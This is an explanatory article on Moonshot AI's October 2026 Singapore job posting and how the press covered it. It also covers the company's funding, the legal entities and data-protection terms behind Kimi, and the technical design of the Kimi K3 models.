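# Moonshot AI's Expansion to Singapore

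## Moonshot AI and its business before the move

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of artificial intelligence models, advertised a commercial job in Singapore in October 2026. The Business Times cited the advertisement in reporting that the company was expanding there (*China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows*, 2026).

Moonshot was selling internationally well before the move to Singapore. Early in 2026 it told investors that it earned more abroad than in China, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. It had about 300 employees at the time, and anyone with a payment card could buy its product online.

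### Founders, investors and staff

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist, founded Moonshot in early 2023 with three fellow graduates of Beijing's Tsinghua University: Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Yang had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and worked at Google and Meta. XLNet, a paper he led, offered a better way to train language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own), and other researchers have cited it more than 10,000 times, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025). The company's Chinese name means "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Kimi, the name Yang uses in English, was first the name of a chatbot and now also covers the underlying models, a coding tool called Kimi Code, and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

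Yang and Zhang Yutao had earlier started Recurrent AI, which raised nearly $100 million, and they left it to set up Moonshot. Five of Recurrent AI's investors then went to arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that the two had begun raising money for the new venture before obtaining the waivers they needed. The parties were still negotiating over equity in September 2026, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026).

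The new company raised money easily. The internet group Alibaba and the venture capital firm HongShan led a $1 billion round in February 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion*. The Wire China reports that Microsoft also took part. Tencent, which owns China's dominant messaging app, invested that year too. IDG Capital led a $500 million round at the end of 2025, and Alibaba and Tencent invested again, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reports that the venture arm of Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, led a $2 billion round in the spring of 2026. The Business Times names the telephone operator China Mobile as another backer. Moonshot competes with some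 of its shareholders, since Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan also release AI models.

How much each of them owns is unclear. Caixin Global found in corporate filings that Yang holds about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity, the Beijing company. The Wire China traced the group's other operations to a Hong Kong holding company whose only shareholder is a Cayman Islands company, but could not establish the outside investors' stakes.

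The best description of the staff comes from Liu (2026), a writer for the Chinese magazine *Renwu* who spent 100 hours inside the company with Moonshot's permission. Moonshot did not pay Liu and had no say over the text. Liu found just over 300 employees, with an average age under 30, and no formal departments, job titles or numerical performance targets. One applicant who had led teams of nearly 1,000 people learned that he would manage about two. The company recruited mostly through friends of existing staff.

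### From Chinese chatbot to foreign developers

Kimi first succeeded in China. The chatbot appeared in October 2023 and could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a long novel. Early in 2024 Moonshot raised the limit to two million, which let users upload many company reports and ask questions about all of them together. Kimi drew so many users that Chinese stock traders began to speak of "Kimi concept stocks", shares in companies with some loose connection to the product. Moonshot also advertised to attract users, and Liu puts its budget for this in that period at tens of millions of yuan a month. By November 2024 the company claimed 36 million monthly users. The Business Times' *What is China's Moonshot AI and why is it roiling markets?* (2026) says Kimi had been China's most popular alternative to ChatGPT. That may overstate its position, since the Chinese tracking site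 AICPB ranked it third by monthly users in August 2024.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a laboratory attached to a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Liu reports that nearly every question at Moonshot's annual staff meeting that spring concerned DeepSeek, and that recruiters asked what to tell candidates who had offers from both companies. Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025) reports that Kimi had dropped to seventh in the same ranking by June. A lower rank does not necessarily mean fewer users, and AICPB counted 50 million Kimi users worldwide in August 2025.

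Management cut the advertising, abandoned the K1 model and put its resources into a larger successor, K2. Some engineers welcomed the shock, and one member of the algorithm team told Liu that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us." DeepSeek had shown that a little-known Chinese company could win respect around the world for the quality of its model with hardly any marketing.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and let anyone download it, a break with its earlier practice. The company had built it for writing software and for agent work, in which a model breaks a job into steps and uses other programs to complete them. According to Reuters, Chinese companies were releasing open models to show what they could do and to attract developers to their technology, including developers abroad. Moonshot attracted developers quickly. In an internal letter at the end of 2025, Yang wrote that overseas revenue from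 software developers had quadrupled between September and November. Moonshot released its next model, K2.5, in January 2026 and told investors that its paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days. All these growth figures come from Moonshot, which did not disclose the starting numbers.

Foreign companies' own statements are firmer evidence. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, reported that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor had acknowledged building one of its main products on K2.5. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, gives two more cases. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief called "lower-level work" in coding. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in June 2026 that the company had halved its AI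 spending by moving more employees onto Kimi and models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. All of this came before Moonshot released Kimi K3, its largest model, in July.

### What the customer pays for

Moonshot does not always earn income when people use Kimi, because it releases models such as Kimi K2 as open-weight models. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model produces good answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that others can download, run and alter the model. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most advanced models private. A hospital with suitable computers could download Kimi K2, adapt it to its own paperwork and use it without sending patients' details to Moonshot. News reports usually call such models "open-source", though strictly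 that term covers more than the weights. The licence on an open-weight model may also set conditions on commercial use.

K2 is far too large to run on an office computer. Its trillion parameters fill a terabyte at one byte each, and the model needs them in fast memory while it works. Most customers therefore rely on a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. Moonshot hosts Kimi, and so can any cloud company that has downloaded the weights and complies with the licence. Airbnb, for example, told Gordon that it used a limited number of Chinese models, all of them open, through "approved U.S.-based service providers." In such an arrangement, the American host collects the customer's money, and the Chinese developer receives a share only if its licence or a separate agreement provides for one.

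Customers can use a hosted model through the Kimi chatbot or through an API (application programming interface). The chatbot has a free version and, according to SiliconANGLE, five subscription levels. The API is a paid connection that lets a company's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive the answers. For example, when a customer writes to an online shop about a late parcel, the shop's software can send the message through the API and get back a draft reply for a clerk, without anyone at the shop opening Kimi.

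API customers pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The Wire China equates a token to roughly four Latin letters or one Chinese character. In July 2026, Gordon put the price of a million output tokens from Kimi K3 at $15. At that price, an English reply of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, costs 1.5 cents. Customers also pay for the tokens in their questions, which adds up when they attach long documents.

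Companies that sell this way often state their size as annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $25 million in June, for example, has annualized revenue of $300 million. Moonshot's annualized revenue reached $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April, according to unnamed sources cited in ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). This figure is not profit, and a company growing that fast has taken in far less than its annualized revenue over the previous twelve months. It will also take in less over the next twelve if its customers leave.

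### Why an online seller might want salespeople

Moonshot doesn't need staff abroad to sell access to Kimi there. A programmer in Toronto or Jakarta can open an account and start sending requests to Kimi the same day. Moonshot's early customers were mostly programmers and people running businesses on their own, according to the market research firm Sacra's profile *Moonshot AI*.

Before a bank lets its staff send customers' data to an outside model, its security team will ask where the computers are, who can read the requests and how long the supplier keeps them. Its lawyers will want a signed contract that settles who pays when something goes wrong, and its engineers will want the name of a person to call when the service fails. A sign-up page can answer some of this in general terms, but large buyers normally expect to negotiate. The review is likely to be harder for a Chinese supplier.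 Airbnb's statement, made while the US Congress was examining its use of Chinese models, used the word "approved", which implies that the company keeps a list of acceptable providers.

Contracts would also make Moonshot's income steadier, because a customer that has spent months on a security review and signed for a year is slower to leave. Developers who pay by the token can switch easily, and many of them buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of competing models through a single connection. In early 2025, a rival's release quickly drew the attention of Moonshot's users away.

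Because Kimi is an open model, a large company that wants it with a contract and support can often get both from a cloud host it already uses, without dealing with Moonshot. Moonshot's salespeople therefore compete with other sellers of the company's own model, and have to offer something those sellers lack, such as a better price, earlier access to new versions or help from the people who built it. Moonshot seems to have had few employees for that work. Liu lists the company's main areas as algorithms, product and engineering, growth, strategy and operations, and "growth" had mostly meant advertising and social media. The Singapore post was for someone to pursue enterprise contracts and partnerships, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI Posts Singapore Role to Commercialize AI Technology* (2026).

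## The October 2026 job posting and what it shows

Moonshot's LinkedIn posting for the Singapore job was dated 20 October 2026. The next day, Reuters reported that the company was expanding into Singapore, and The Business Times published the report. Reuters had also found a company in Singapore's business registry that Moonshot set up in 2023. Moonshot did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about its plans.

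Reuters therefore inferred the "expansion" from a job advertisement. The inference is reasonable, since a company seeking a salesperson in Singapore presumably hopes to sell more from there. But Moonshot has not publicly announced an expansion, and most of the articles that followed over the next day or so added no evidence to Reuters' report. The exception was EconoTimes, which described the job in some detail.

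### The job and its terms

The job title was "Business Builder & Ecosystem". In the software business, an ecosystem usually means the outside companies that build on a product, resell it or connect their own products to it. According to EconoTimes, the job was full-time and would involve pursuing contracts and partnerships and testing new business models. Moonshot described sustainable "monetization" of AI as a challenge that the new employee would work on.

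Moonshot has good reason to worry about this. In July 2026 the head of its enterprise business told the press that API calls brought in 70% of its revenue from business customers, according to 周 (2026) in *穿DeepSeek女仆装的唐飞虎要走了，Kimi还得抢开发者*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. That income depends on customers getting past the trial stage. For example, an online shop that connects Kimi to its customer-service system will first try a few questions, which earns Moonshot very little. Steady payments can begin only once the shop uses the system with real customers, and many trials never get that far.

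Moonshot wanted someone who could "translate early wins into scalable revenue, strategic partnerships, and market presence". It is unclear what the early wins were or whether any were in Singapore. Applicants could have a background in sales, venture capital, consulting, product development or engineering, which is a wide range for a sales job. A company with an established sales operation would more typically look for someone who had already sold similar software, for example to banks in Southeast Asia. Moonshot seems to have wanted a generalist who could help work out who its customers were and what they would pay for.

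The advertised base pay was SGD 100,000 to SGD 500,000 a year, very roughly US$80,000 to US$390,000. Moonshot could hire someone a few years into a career at the bottom of that range and could probably attract a senior executive at the top. The range is too wide to show how important the company considers the job, and it doesn't show what anyone has been paid.

Moonshot also listed a possible bonus, a commission, a sign-on bonus and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that an employee normally receives in stages by staying with the company. Because Moonshot's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, an employee could not easily sell them, and much of their appeal would depend on a future listing. The commission is more surprising, because Liu found that Moonshot sets its staff no numerical performance targets, and a company can't pay commission without counting what each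 person sells. Moonshot may be willing to manage salespeople differently from its engineers.

Neither Reuters nor EconoTimes reported whom the employee would answer to, which countries the job covered or whether they would have colleagues in Singapore. As of early December 2026, this was the only Moonshot opening in Singapore to have made the news, though the company may have listed others on its own careers page.

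### How the story grew

The company Moonshot registered in Singapore in 2023 was already the one contracting with Kimi's users when Reuters reported the job posting. Even the Reuters headline, "China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows", therefore went slightly beyond the evidence by suggesting that Moonshot was about to start operating there.

AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, ran the same text about two and a half hours after The Business Times. The Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报) followed at 5:32 pm with *中国AI公司月之暗面在新加坡开展业务 招募销售人才* (2026), which stayed close to the Reuters report and credited Reuters for the registry details. It didn't mention that Moonshot had not responded, so its readers had less reason to notice that the company had not confirmed the news.

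Other outlets went further than Reuters. China Money Network's *China's Moonshot AI Expands to Singapore with New Sales Role Listed* (2026), a rewrite of the Reuters report, credited Moonshot with a "clear commitment" to growing beyond China. That may well be true, but the Reuters report contains no such statement. The rewrite also described the company as "tight-lipped", while Reuters had reported only that Moonshot did not answer immediately, which can happen when a company has just a few hours to reply before publication.

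The largest change came in Thailand, where the news site PostToday (2026) reported that Moonshot was "officially" entering the Singapore market, although it acknowledged that the company had not commented. PostToday turned the "market presence" that Moonshot wanted into a presence in the regional market, and ended by describing a move of the company's operating base to Singapore. It credited Bloomberg for the news, but its facts about the job closely match those in the Reuters report.

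Moving the operating base would be a far bigger step than hiring a salesperson. It would normally mean managers or engineers leaving Beijing, and it would raise legal questions in both countries. Nothing in the published terms of the job suggests such a move. Nearly all of these articles relied on the same advertisement and registry search, though someone who read several could easily think that newsrooms had confirmed the expansion independently.

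### Is Moonshot "on the offensive"?

The French technology site Clubic used the most dramatic wording. *Moonshot AI s'exporte à Singapour* (Rochefort, 2026), published on 22 October, says that the company "passe à l'offensive" (goes on the offensive). Its summary adds that Moonshot wants to turn the success of its latest model into revenue, to the displeasure of the United States, whose government has made accusations against the company.

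The point about revenue is fair, since Moonshot used much the same language in the advertisement. The argument about timing is less convincing, because Moonshot was already earning more abroad than in China months before it advertised the job, without a known sales team in Singapore.

Moonshot's actions elsewhere are better evidence of a commercial push. Huxiu reported in February that the company had expanded its API team into a separate business line under its president, Zhang Yutong. In June, Moonshot reportedly recruited Jin Wenyi, who had spent nine years building the international business of miHoYo, the Chinese maker of the video game *Genshin Impact*. Jin had joined about two weeks earlier to run Kimi-related business, according to *报道称米哈游前国际化总裁金雯怡加盟Kimi* (杨, 2026), an article on the news site DoNews that relays another outlet's account.

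At miHoYo, Jin set up overseas publishing, local adaptation and player communities from scratch, and one early game reached more than 200 countries and regions. If the report is right, hiring Jin is stronger evidence of Moonshot's ambitions abroad than an unfilled sales job. However, selling games to players is different from negotiating with a bank's lawyers and security staff, and 杨 does not say whether Jin would handle foreign business.

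Moonshot was also hiring more generally. On 9 September it began recruiting students due to graduate in 2027 and 2028, along with interns from any year of study, according to *月之暗面开启校招* (2026), a notice from the Chinese financial news service Sina Finance (新浪财经). One more commercial vacancy is unremarkable for a company that was growing quickly. "Offensive" may be a fair description of Moonshot's efforts to make money in 2026 as a whole, but it seems too strong for the part of those efforts visible in Singapore.

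### What one advertisement can establish

The advertisement is good evidence that in October 2026 Moonshot intended to hire someone to sell Kimi from Singapore and was prepared to pay well. It is weak evidence about nearly everything else. Companies sometimes withdraw advertisements, give the job to an existing employee or leave it open for months while they decide whether they need the role.

Moonshot's Chinese rival Z.ai advertised a similar job earlier in 2026, titled *Global Business Development Beijing/Singapore*. Z.ai wanted someone with two to five years' experience to lead its expansion in the member countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The successful applicant could work in either city, so the job might not have put anyone in Singapore. Seventeen days after the advertisement went up, people could still be "among the first 10 applicants", according to the recruitment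 site. EconoTimes describes Moonshot's job as based in Singapore, which makes it a somewhat firmer sign of a local presence, but only if the company fills it.

Moonshot would not need an office for one salesperson, who could work from home or a rented desk and spend much of the week visiting customers. There is also no sign of a research team. Moonshot would accept applicants with engineering experience, but probably because they would have to explain a technical product to technical buyers. The published terms do not include the name of any customer or partner, or indicate how many more people Moonshot might hire.

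The advertisement's emphasis on testing business models suggests an early and fairly cheap experiment. For the cost of one salary, Moonshot could find out whether companies in the region want to buy from it directly. Alternatively, the company may have already decided to open a regional office and be starting with the commercial job. The advertisement fits both explanations. Several vacancies at once, especially for support engineers and a country manager, would favour the second, as would a lease or a signed customer in Singapore.

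### News since October

By early December 2026, there was no public report of Moonshot filling the job, opening a Singapore office or signing a local partner, and no sign of a company statement about its plans there. The plan may still be going ahead, since six weeks is a short time in which to recruit a senior person, and private companies often hire salespeople without announcing it.

The closest thing to a follow-up came on 25 November, when Moonshot announced an international recruitment plan. It included jobs in developer relations, which involves helping outside programmers use a company's product and passing their complaints to its engineers. According to 周, the new hires would write sample code and tutorials, give technical talks and answer developers' questions. The article does not mention Singapore, but the work would support a salesperson there, because a customer whose engineers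 cannot get Kimi running is unlikely to sign a contract.

Two days later Moonshot's head of developer relations, Tang Feihu, wrote on X that he had spoken to the company about leaving. One reason he gave was that his personal remarks were affecting Kimi, since people could read anything he posted as the view of a Moonshot employee. He then reposted an advertisement for a developer relations job at Anthropic. Moonshot was therefore recruiting internationally for developer relations while its head of that work was preparing to leave. The company had not commented publicly by 29 November.

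Moonshot gained a new sales channel in November, though not one specific to Singapore. On 6 November a faster version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its main model since October, became available on Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business sells access to AI models. A company in Singapore that already uses Amazon's cloud could try Kimi there without speaking to a Moonshot salesperson. On 5 November Moonshot had also begun offering to run customers' agents on its own cloud service. 周 notes that customers now have harder questions than how to send a first request to the model, such as what an agent may have access to, what happens when a task breaks off halfway and whether they can predict the monthly bill. A local employee could help answer those questions, if Moonshot hires one.

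## The Singapore company behind Kimi's user contracts

Moonshot registered its Singapore company on 6 July 2023, according to *MOONSHOT AI PTE. LTD*, an entry in the online company directory companieshouse.sg. That was about three months before the Kimi chatbot appeared in China and more than three years before Moonshot advertised the sales job in Singapore. The company was called Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd. until June 2026, when it became Novascent Private Limited, according to registry records cited in the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried.

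The directory still uses the old name. It describes the business as software development and gives an address in Sunshine Plaza on Bencoolen Street. Singapore requires every company to have a local address and at least one director who normally lives there, and many foreign owners pay a corporate services firm to provide both. The listing therefore doesn't show whether Novascent has an office or staff in Singapore. The directory also gives a registration number, which a Singapore company keeps when it changes its name. For a small fee, anyone can use that number to buy an official profile listing the current directors and shareholders.

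Moonshot does not seem to have explained the new name publicly. It may have wanted a name that foreign customers would not immediately associate with a Chinese company, or it may have had a trademark problem, since many businesses use the word "moonshot". Both are guesses. Other Chinese AI developers also contract through Singapore companies with unfamiliar names. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* lists Jingsheng Hengxing Technology as the company responsible for users' data, and Alibaba's *Terms of Service* (2025) lists Neuralnetics as the company that users of Alibaba's international AI tools contract with. The name Novascent is therefore only weak evidence that Moonshot wanted to hide something, though giving up a recognizable name is a more deliberate step than starting with an obscure one.

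A renamed company is still the same company under Singapore law, so a customer who signed a contract with Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd. now has a contract with Novascent.

### Which company a user deals with

Kimi's terms of service and privacy policies are confusing when read in date order, because they make it look as though Moonshot moved its users to Beijing and then back to Singapore. The Singapore company was the contracting party in January 2026, the Beijing company appeared in a privacy policy that took effect on 4 August, and Novascent appeared in terms that took effect on 13 August.

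The November version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), published on kimi.com, applies only to users in mainland China. Moonshot directs everyone else to kimi.ai, which has its own terms.

| Document | Effective date (2026) | Company | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | 21 January | Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd., Singapore | Probably users outside mainland China |
| Privacy policy for kimi.com | 4 August | Beijing Moonshot Technology | Users of kimi.com, with no stated limit by country |
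| Terms of service reported by EconoTimes | 13 August | Novascent, Singapore | Probably users outside mainland China |
| Terms of service for kimi.com | 12 November | Beijing Moonshot Technology and its affiliates | Users in mainland China |

Whether a user contracts with the Beijing company or a Singapore one therefore depends mainly on where the user is, regardless of nationality, and each website now serves one group. Only the change from Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd. to Novascent depends on the date. A German living in Shanghai falls under the Beijing company's terms, while a Chinese student in London should use kimi.ai, as should anyone in Hong Kong.

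It is less clear when Moonshot divided the websites this way. The January terms were on kimi.com, but by 20 July the Beijing company described itself as that site's operator in Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026). The two companies may have had separate terms even earlier. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists only the Beijing company as the legal entity and gives subscription prices in yuan, which suggests its researchers examined the Chinese service.

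### A subscriber outside China

According to EconoTimes' account of the August terms, someone in Manila who opens a kimi.ai account and pays for a monthly subscription has a contract with Novascent.

If she has a dispute with the company, the January terms are the best guide to what would happen. They applied Singapore law and required the two sides to negotiate for up to 60 days before starting a formal case. The dispute would then go to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the case instead of a court. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre would administer it in English, and the user had to file any claim within a year of the event. EconoTimes does not report whether the August terms kept these rules. A user in mainland China, by contrast, has a contract under Chinese law and can sue in the court for the Beijing company's district.

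This kind of arbitration suits a company with a large contract much better than a translator who wants a refund, since the fees would probably exceed the refund. Consumer law in her own country may give her rights that the contract cannot remove. Even if she won, the award would be against Novascent and not automatically against its parent, and no public information shows how much money Novascent has.

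Novascent is also the controller of the translator's data, according to EconoTimes. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal information and is responsible for that use. It does not have to keep the data in its own country, and EconoTimes does not report where Novascent keeps it. For kimi.com, the Beijing company commits in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) to store personal information in China and not to send it abroad without the user's separate consent. Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, an English-language help page on the same site, also gives mainland China as the location. The translator can't assume from this that her data is stored in either China or Singapore, so she would need to look for a specific commitment in the kimi.ai privacy policy.

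The rules for kimi.com give some idea of who else might receive her data. The Beijing company may share personal information with affiliates, technical contractors and payment processors. It may also give advertising partners anonymized information, but not conversations. On the help page, Moonshot AI promises not to give conversations to anyone, including affiliates, unless the user consents or the law or a product feature requires it. The exception for product features could be broad. If engineers in Beijing run the model for Novascent's customers, they may need access to the systems that handle the translator's messages. Moonshot has no known engineering team in Singapore, so some access from Beijing seems likely.

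Whether Moonshot may train its models on a user's text depends more on the product than on the country. Under the January terms, the company could use customers' content to improve its service unless they opted out. On kimi.com, Moonshot says it first removes details that could identify a person. That is hard to do reliably, because an unusual medical history or a draft contract can identify someone without containing a name. To opt out on that site, a user writes to customer support, proves her identity and waits up to 30 days. The choice covers the whole account, so she cannot exclude a single file. Moonshot promises to keep her past conversations out of the training data as well, but opting out does not undo any training that has already used them.

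Business customers get better terms. In *Data Processing and Security*, Moonshot AI promises not to train on anything a customer sends through the API and to keep different customers' data separate. It also promises not to keep the data "for training purposes" after the request, which leaves open whether it keeps the data for other reasons, such as investigating abuse. The equivalent help page on kimi.ai, *Data processing & security*, adds that Moonshot's automatic check for prohibited content does not store the original data, and that customers can delete files they have uploaded.

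Moonshot also doesn't train on data from Kimi Business, its plan for companies. Customers can ask for a data processing agreement, a contract that limits what a supplier may do with the personal data it handles for a customer. These protections don't cover work documents that employees paste into their personal Kimi accounts.

### What Singapore's data protection law adds

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 covers private organizations that collect, use or disclose personal data in Singapore, wherever the people concerned live. A company like Novascent must tell people why it wants their data and usually needs their consent. It must also protect the data, let people see and correct it, and stop keeping it once there is no legal or business need. The company must appoint someone to be responsible for its compliance.

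The company must notify the Personal Data Protection Commission within three days of concluding that a leak is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people. The commission can fine a company up to S$1 million, or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher.

The Act lets companies use personal data without consent to improve their products, provided that they could not reasonably do so with anonymous data and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. In 2024 guidelines, the commission explained how this exception can apply to developing AI systems. Moonshot's offer to let users opt out of training may therefore go further than Singapore law requires in some cases.

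Before sending personal data abroad, a company must make sure that the recipient will protect the data to a standard comparable to Singapore's. It can usually do this with a contract, or with binding rules for companies in the same group. The Act has no list of approved countries and does not require permission for each transfer. Novascent could therefore lawfully send data to Beijing under a suitable agreement with its parent. If the Beijing company only processed the data on Novascent's behalf, Novascent would be as responsible for the processing as if it had done it itself. This benefits users because the commission would have a company in Singapore to investigate and fine.

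The benefit has limits. If the translator's messages go straight from Manila to a server in China, it is debatable how much of the Act applies, since it mainly covers what organizations do in Singapore. The Act also protects only information about people, so a bank that sends its source code to Kimi has to rely on its contract and trade secret law.

### Access by the Chinese state

A contract between Novascent and its parent cannot bind the Chinese government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. More specifically, the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. It also bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without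 official approval, which could hinder an investigation from Singapore.

Moonshot acknowledges part of this in its privacy policy for kimi.com, which lists cases in which it may process personal information without consent, including national security, criminal investigations and "instructions from government authorities". The policy covers the Beijing company's service, so it is not direct evidence of what happens to data on kimi.ai. But Chinese law applies to the Beijing company and its staff whichever website a user chooses. If they hold or can access foreign users' data, a Singapore contract does not put that data out of the Chinese state's reach.

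Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law extends. Some point out that it requires cooperation only "in accordance with the law", and that it does not clearly cover data held abroad by a foreign subsidiary. Others reply that a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse a request, whatever the wording, and that the public would probably never hear about it. American companies must also hand over data when their government obtains a valid order, but they can challenge such orders in independent courts and sometimes do. It probably makes sense for a foreign customer to consider how much harm would follow if the authorities saw the data, which may differ between, for example, a translator of restaurant menus and a defence contractor.

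In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, €530 million in a case involving a similar arrangement. TikTok had kept European users' data mainly on servers in Singapore and the United States. Most of the fine was for letting staff in China open that data remotely without showing that it had protection equivalent to Europe's. European law is stricter than Singapore's here because it requires a company to check whether the destination country's laws would undermine its contract. It can also apply to Novascent, since it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union.

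Moonshot AI's assurances are mostly about ordinary security. On kimi.com, the company says it encrypts personal information, limits employees' access to what their work requires, and monitors its systems for unusual access. These measures can protect users from hackers and curious employees, but they do little against a lawful demand to the company for user data, because its systems must process messages in readable form to answer them.

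Customers also have little independent evidence that the measures work as described. The AI Agent Index found no sign that Kimi's agent complied with existing standards, but its entry dates from the K2 generation of models, and Moonshot may have obtained certificates since. A corporate buyer would want to see any certificates, along with a written list of the countries from which staff can open the buyer's data.

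### Running Kimi without Moonshot

A business that runs an open-weight Kimi model on its own servers avoids most of these questions. Suppose an insurer in Kuala Lumpur uses such a model to summarize medical claims. The claims and summaries stay on the insurer's internal network. Moonshot receives neither, so the Chinese authorities could not obtain them from Moonshot. The insurer still has to follow the model's licence and must secure the data itself.

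The software used with the weights can send data out, even though the weights themselves cannot. An agent that searches the web will pass parts of a prompt to a search service, and some programs report usage to their makers. The insurer's engineers would need to check and block outgoing connections. Keeping the data private also does not make the model's answers more accurate or less biased.

Kimi K3 needs even more memory than K2. EconoTimes reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. That is more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, a common setup for a powerful AI server.

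Most businesses will therefore use a cloud host. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst who expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once Moonshot released the weights. A customer's prompts go to the host and need not reach Moonshot, but the customer should check the host's contract to confirm this and to see where the host stores the prompts and whether it may train on them.

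## The models on sale and what they cost

A Moonshot salesperson in Singapore would mainly sell Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company announced on 23 October 2026, three days after the date on the job posting. K3.1 Pro has the same size and design as Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, but it has been trained further and costs a third less. A new customer therefore has little reason to choose K3.

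### How Kimi K3 works

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Moonshot can run such a large model at a tolerable cost because each token passes through only a small part of it. K3 has 93 layers, which process a token one after another, and all but one of them contain 896 small sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a component called the router picks just 16 experts for the token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face. Engineers call this design a sparse mixture of experts. Despite the name, the experts don't usually correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. They develop their roles during training, and those roles are often hard to describe.

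Some parts of the model, including two shared experts in each of these layers, process every token. In total, about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the model, are used for each token. The amount of arithmetic grows roughly with that number, so K3 needs about a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic of an equally large model that used all its parameters for every token.

The design doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and fetching them from a disk would be far too slow. A host therefore has to keep all the experts loaded in its chips' fast memory. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at 1.56 terabytes. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Such a server normally has eight B300s with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total,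 which leaves some room for customers' conversations. One server can therefore run the model, but a service with many thousands of users needs many more. The chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so hosting K3 makes financial sense mainly for companies with steady demand.

K3 can process up to about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. This limit is called the context window. Long texts require a lot of computation and memory in most language models because a standard model uses stored data about every earlier token to produce each new one. Doubling the length of the text doubles the memory this data takes up.

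Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing notes with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates after each token, overwriting some of the older information. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a custom version of Gated DeltaNet, an existing memory-saving technique. A fixed summary loses detail, such as the exact sum in a contract clause several hundred pages earlier. Moonshot therefore used Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of the layers and kept a form of full attention in the other 24, where the model can still look up any earlier token directly.

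Moonshot added Attention Residuals to solve a different problem, caused by the large number of layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. After dozens of additions, an early layer's contribution is hard to pick out. Attention Residuals let a later layer give more weight to whichever earlier results are useful for the token it is processing.

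Moonshot AI estimates in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that these changes, along with sparser experts and better training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. Customers can't check this estimate or convert it into a price.

### What the extra training changed

When Moonshot launched K3 in July, it acknowledged that the model trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, also ranked K3 behind both, giving it 57 points to Fable 5's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59. Since the launch, Moonshot has faced accusations that it trained K3 on Claude's outputs.

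K3 was more likely than the earlier Kimi K2.6 to guess when it didn't know an answer, a weakness that would matter to a bank or a law firm. When it didn't get a factual question right, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis. It also answered more of the questions correctly, 46% compared with 33%.

Moonshot used more computing power on reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro and did not repeat pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The tasks came from hundreds of fields, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

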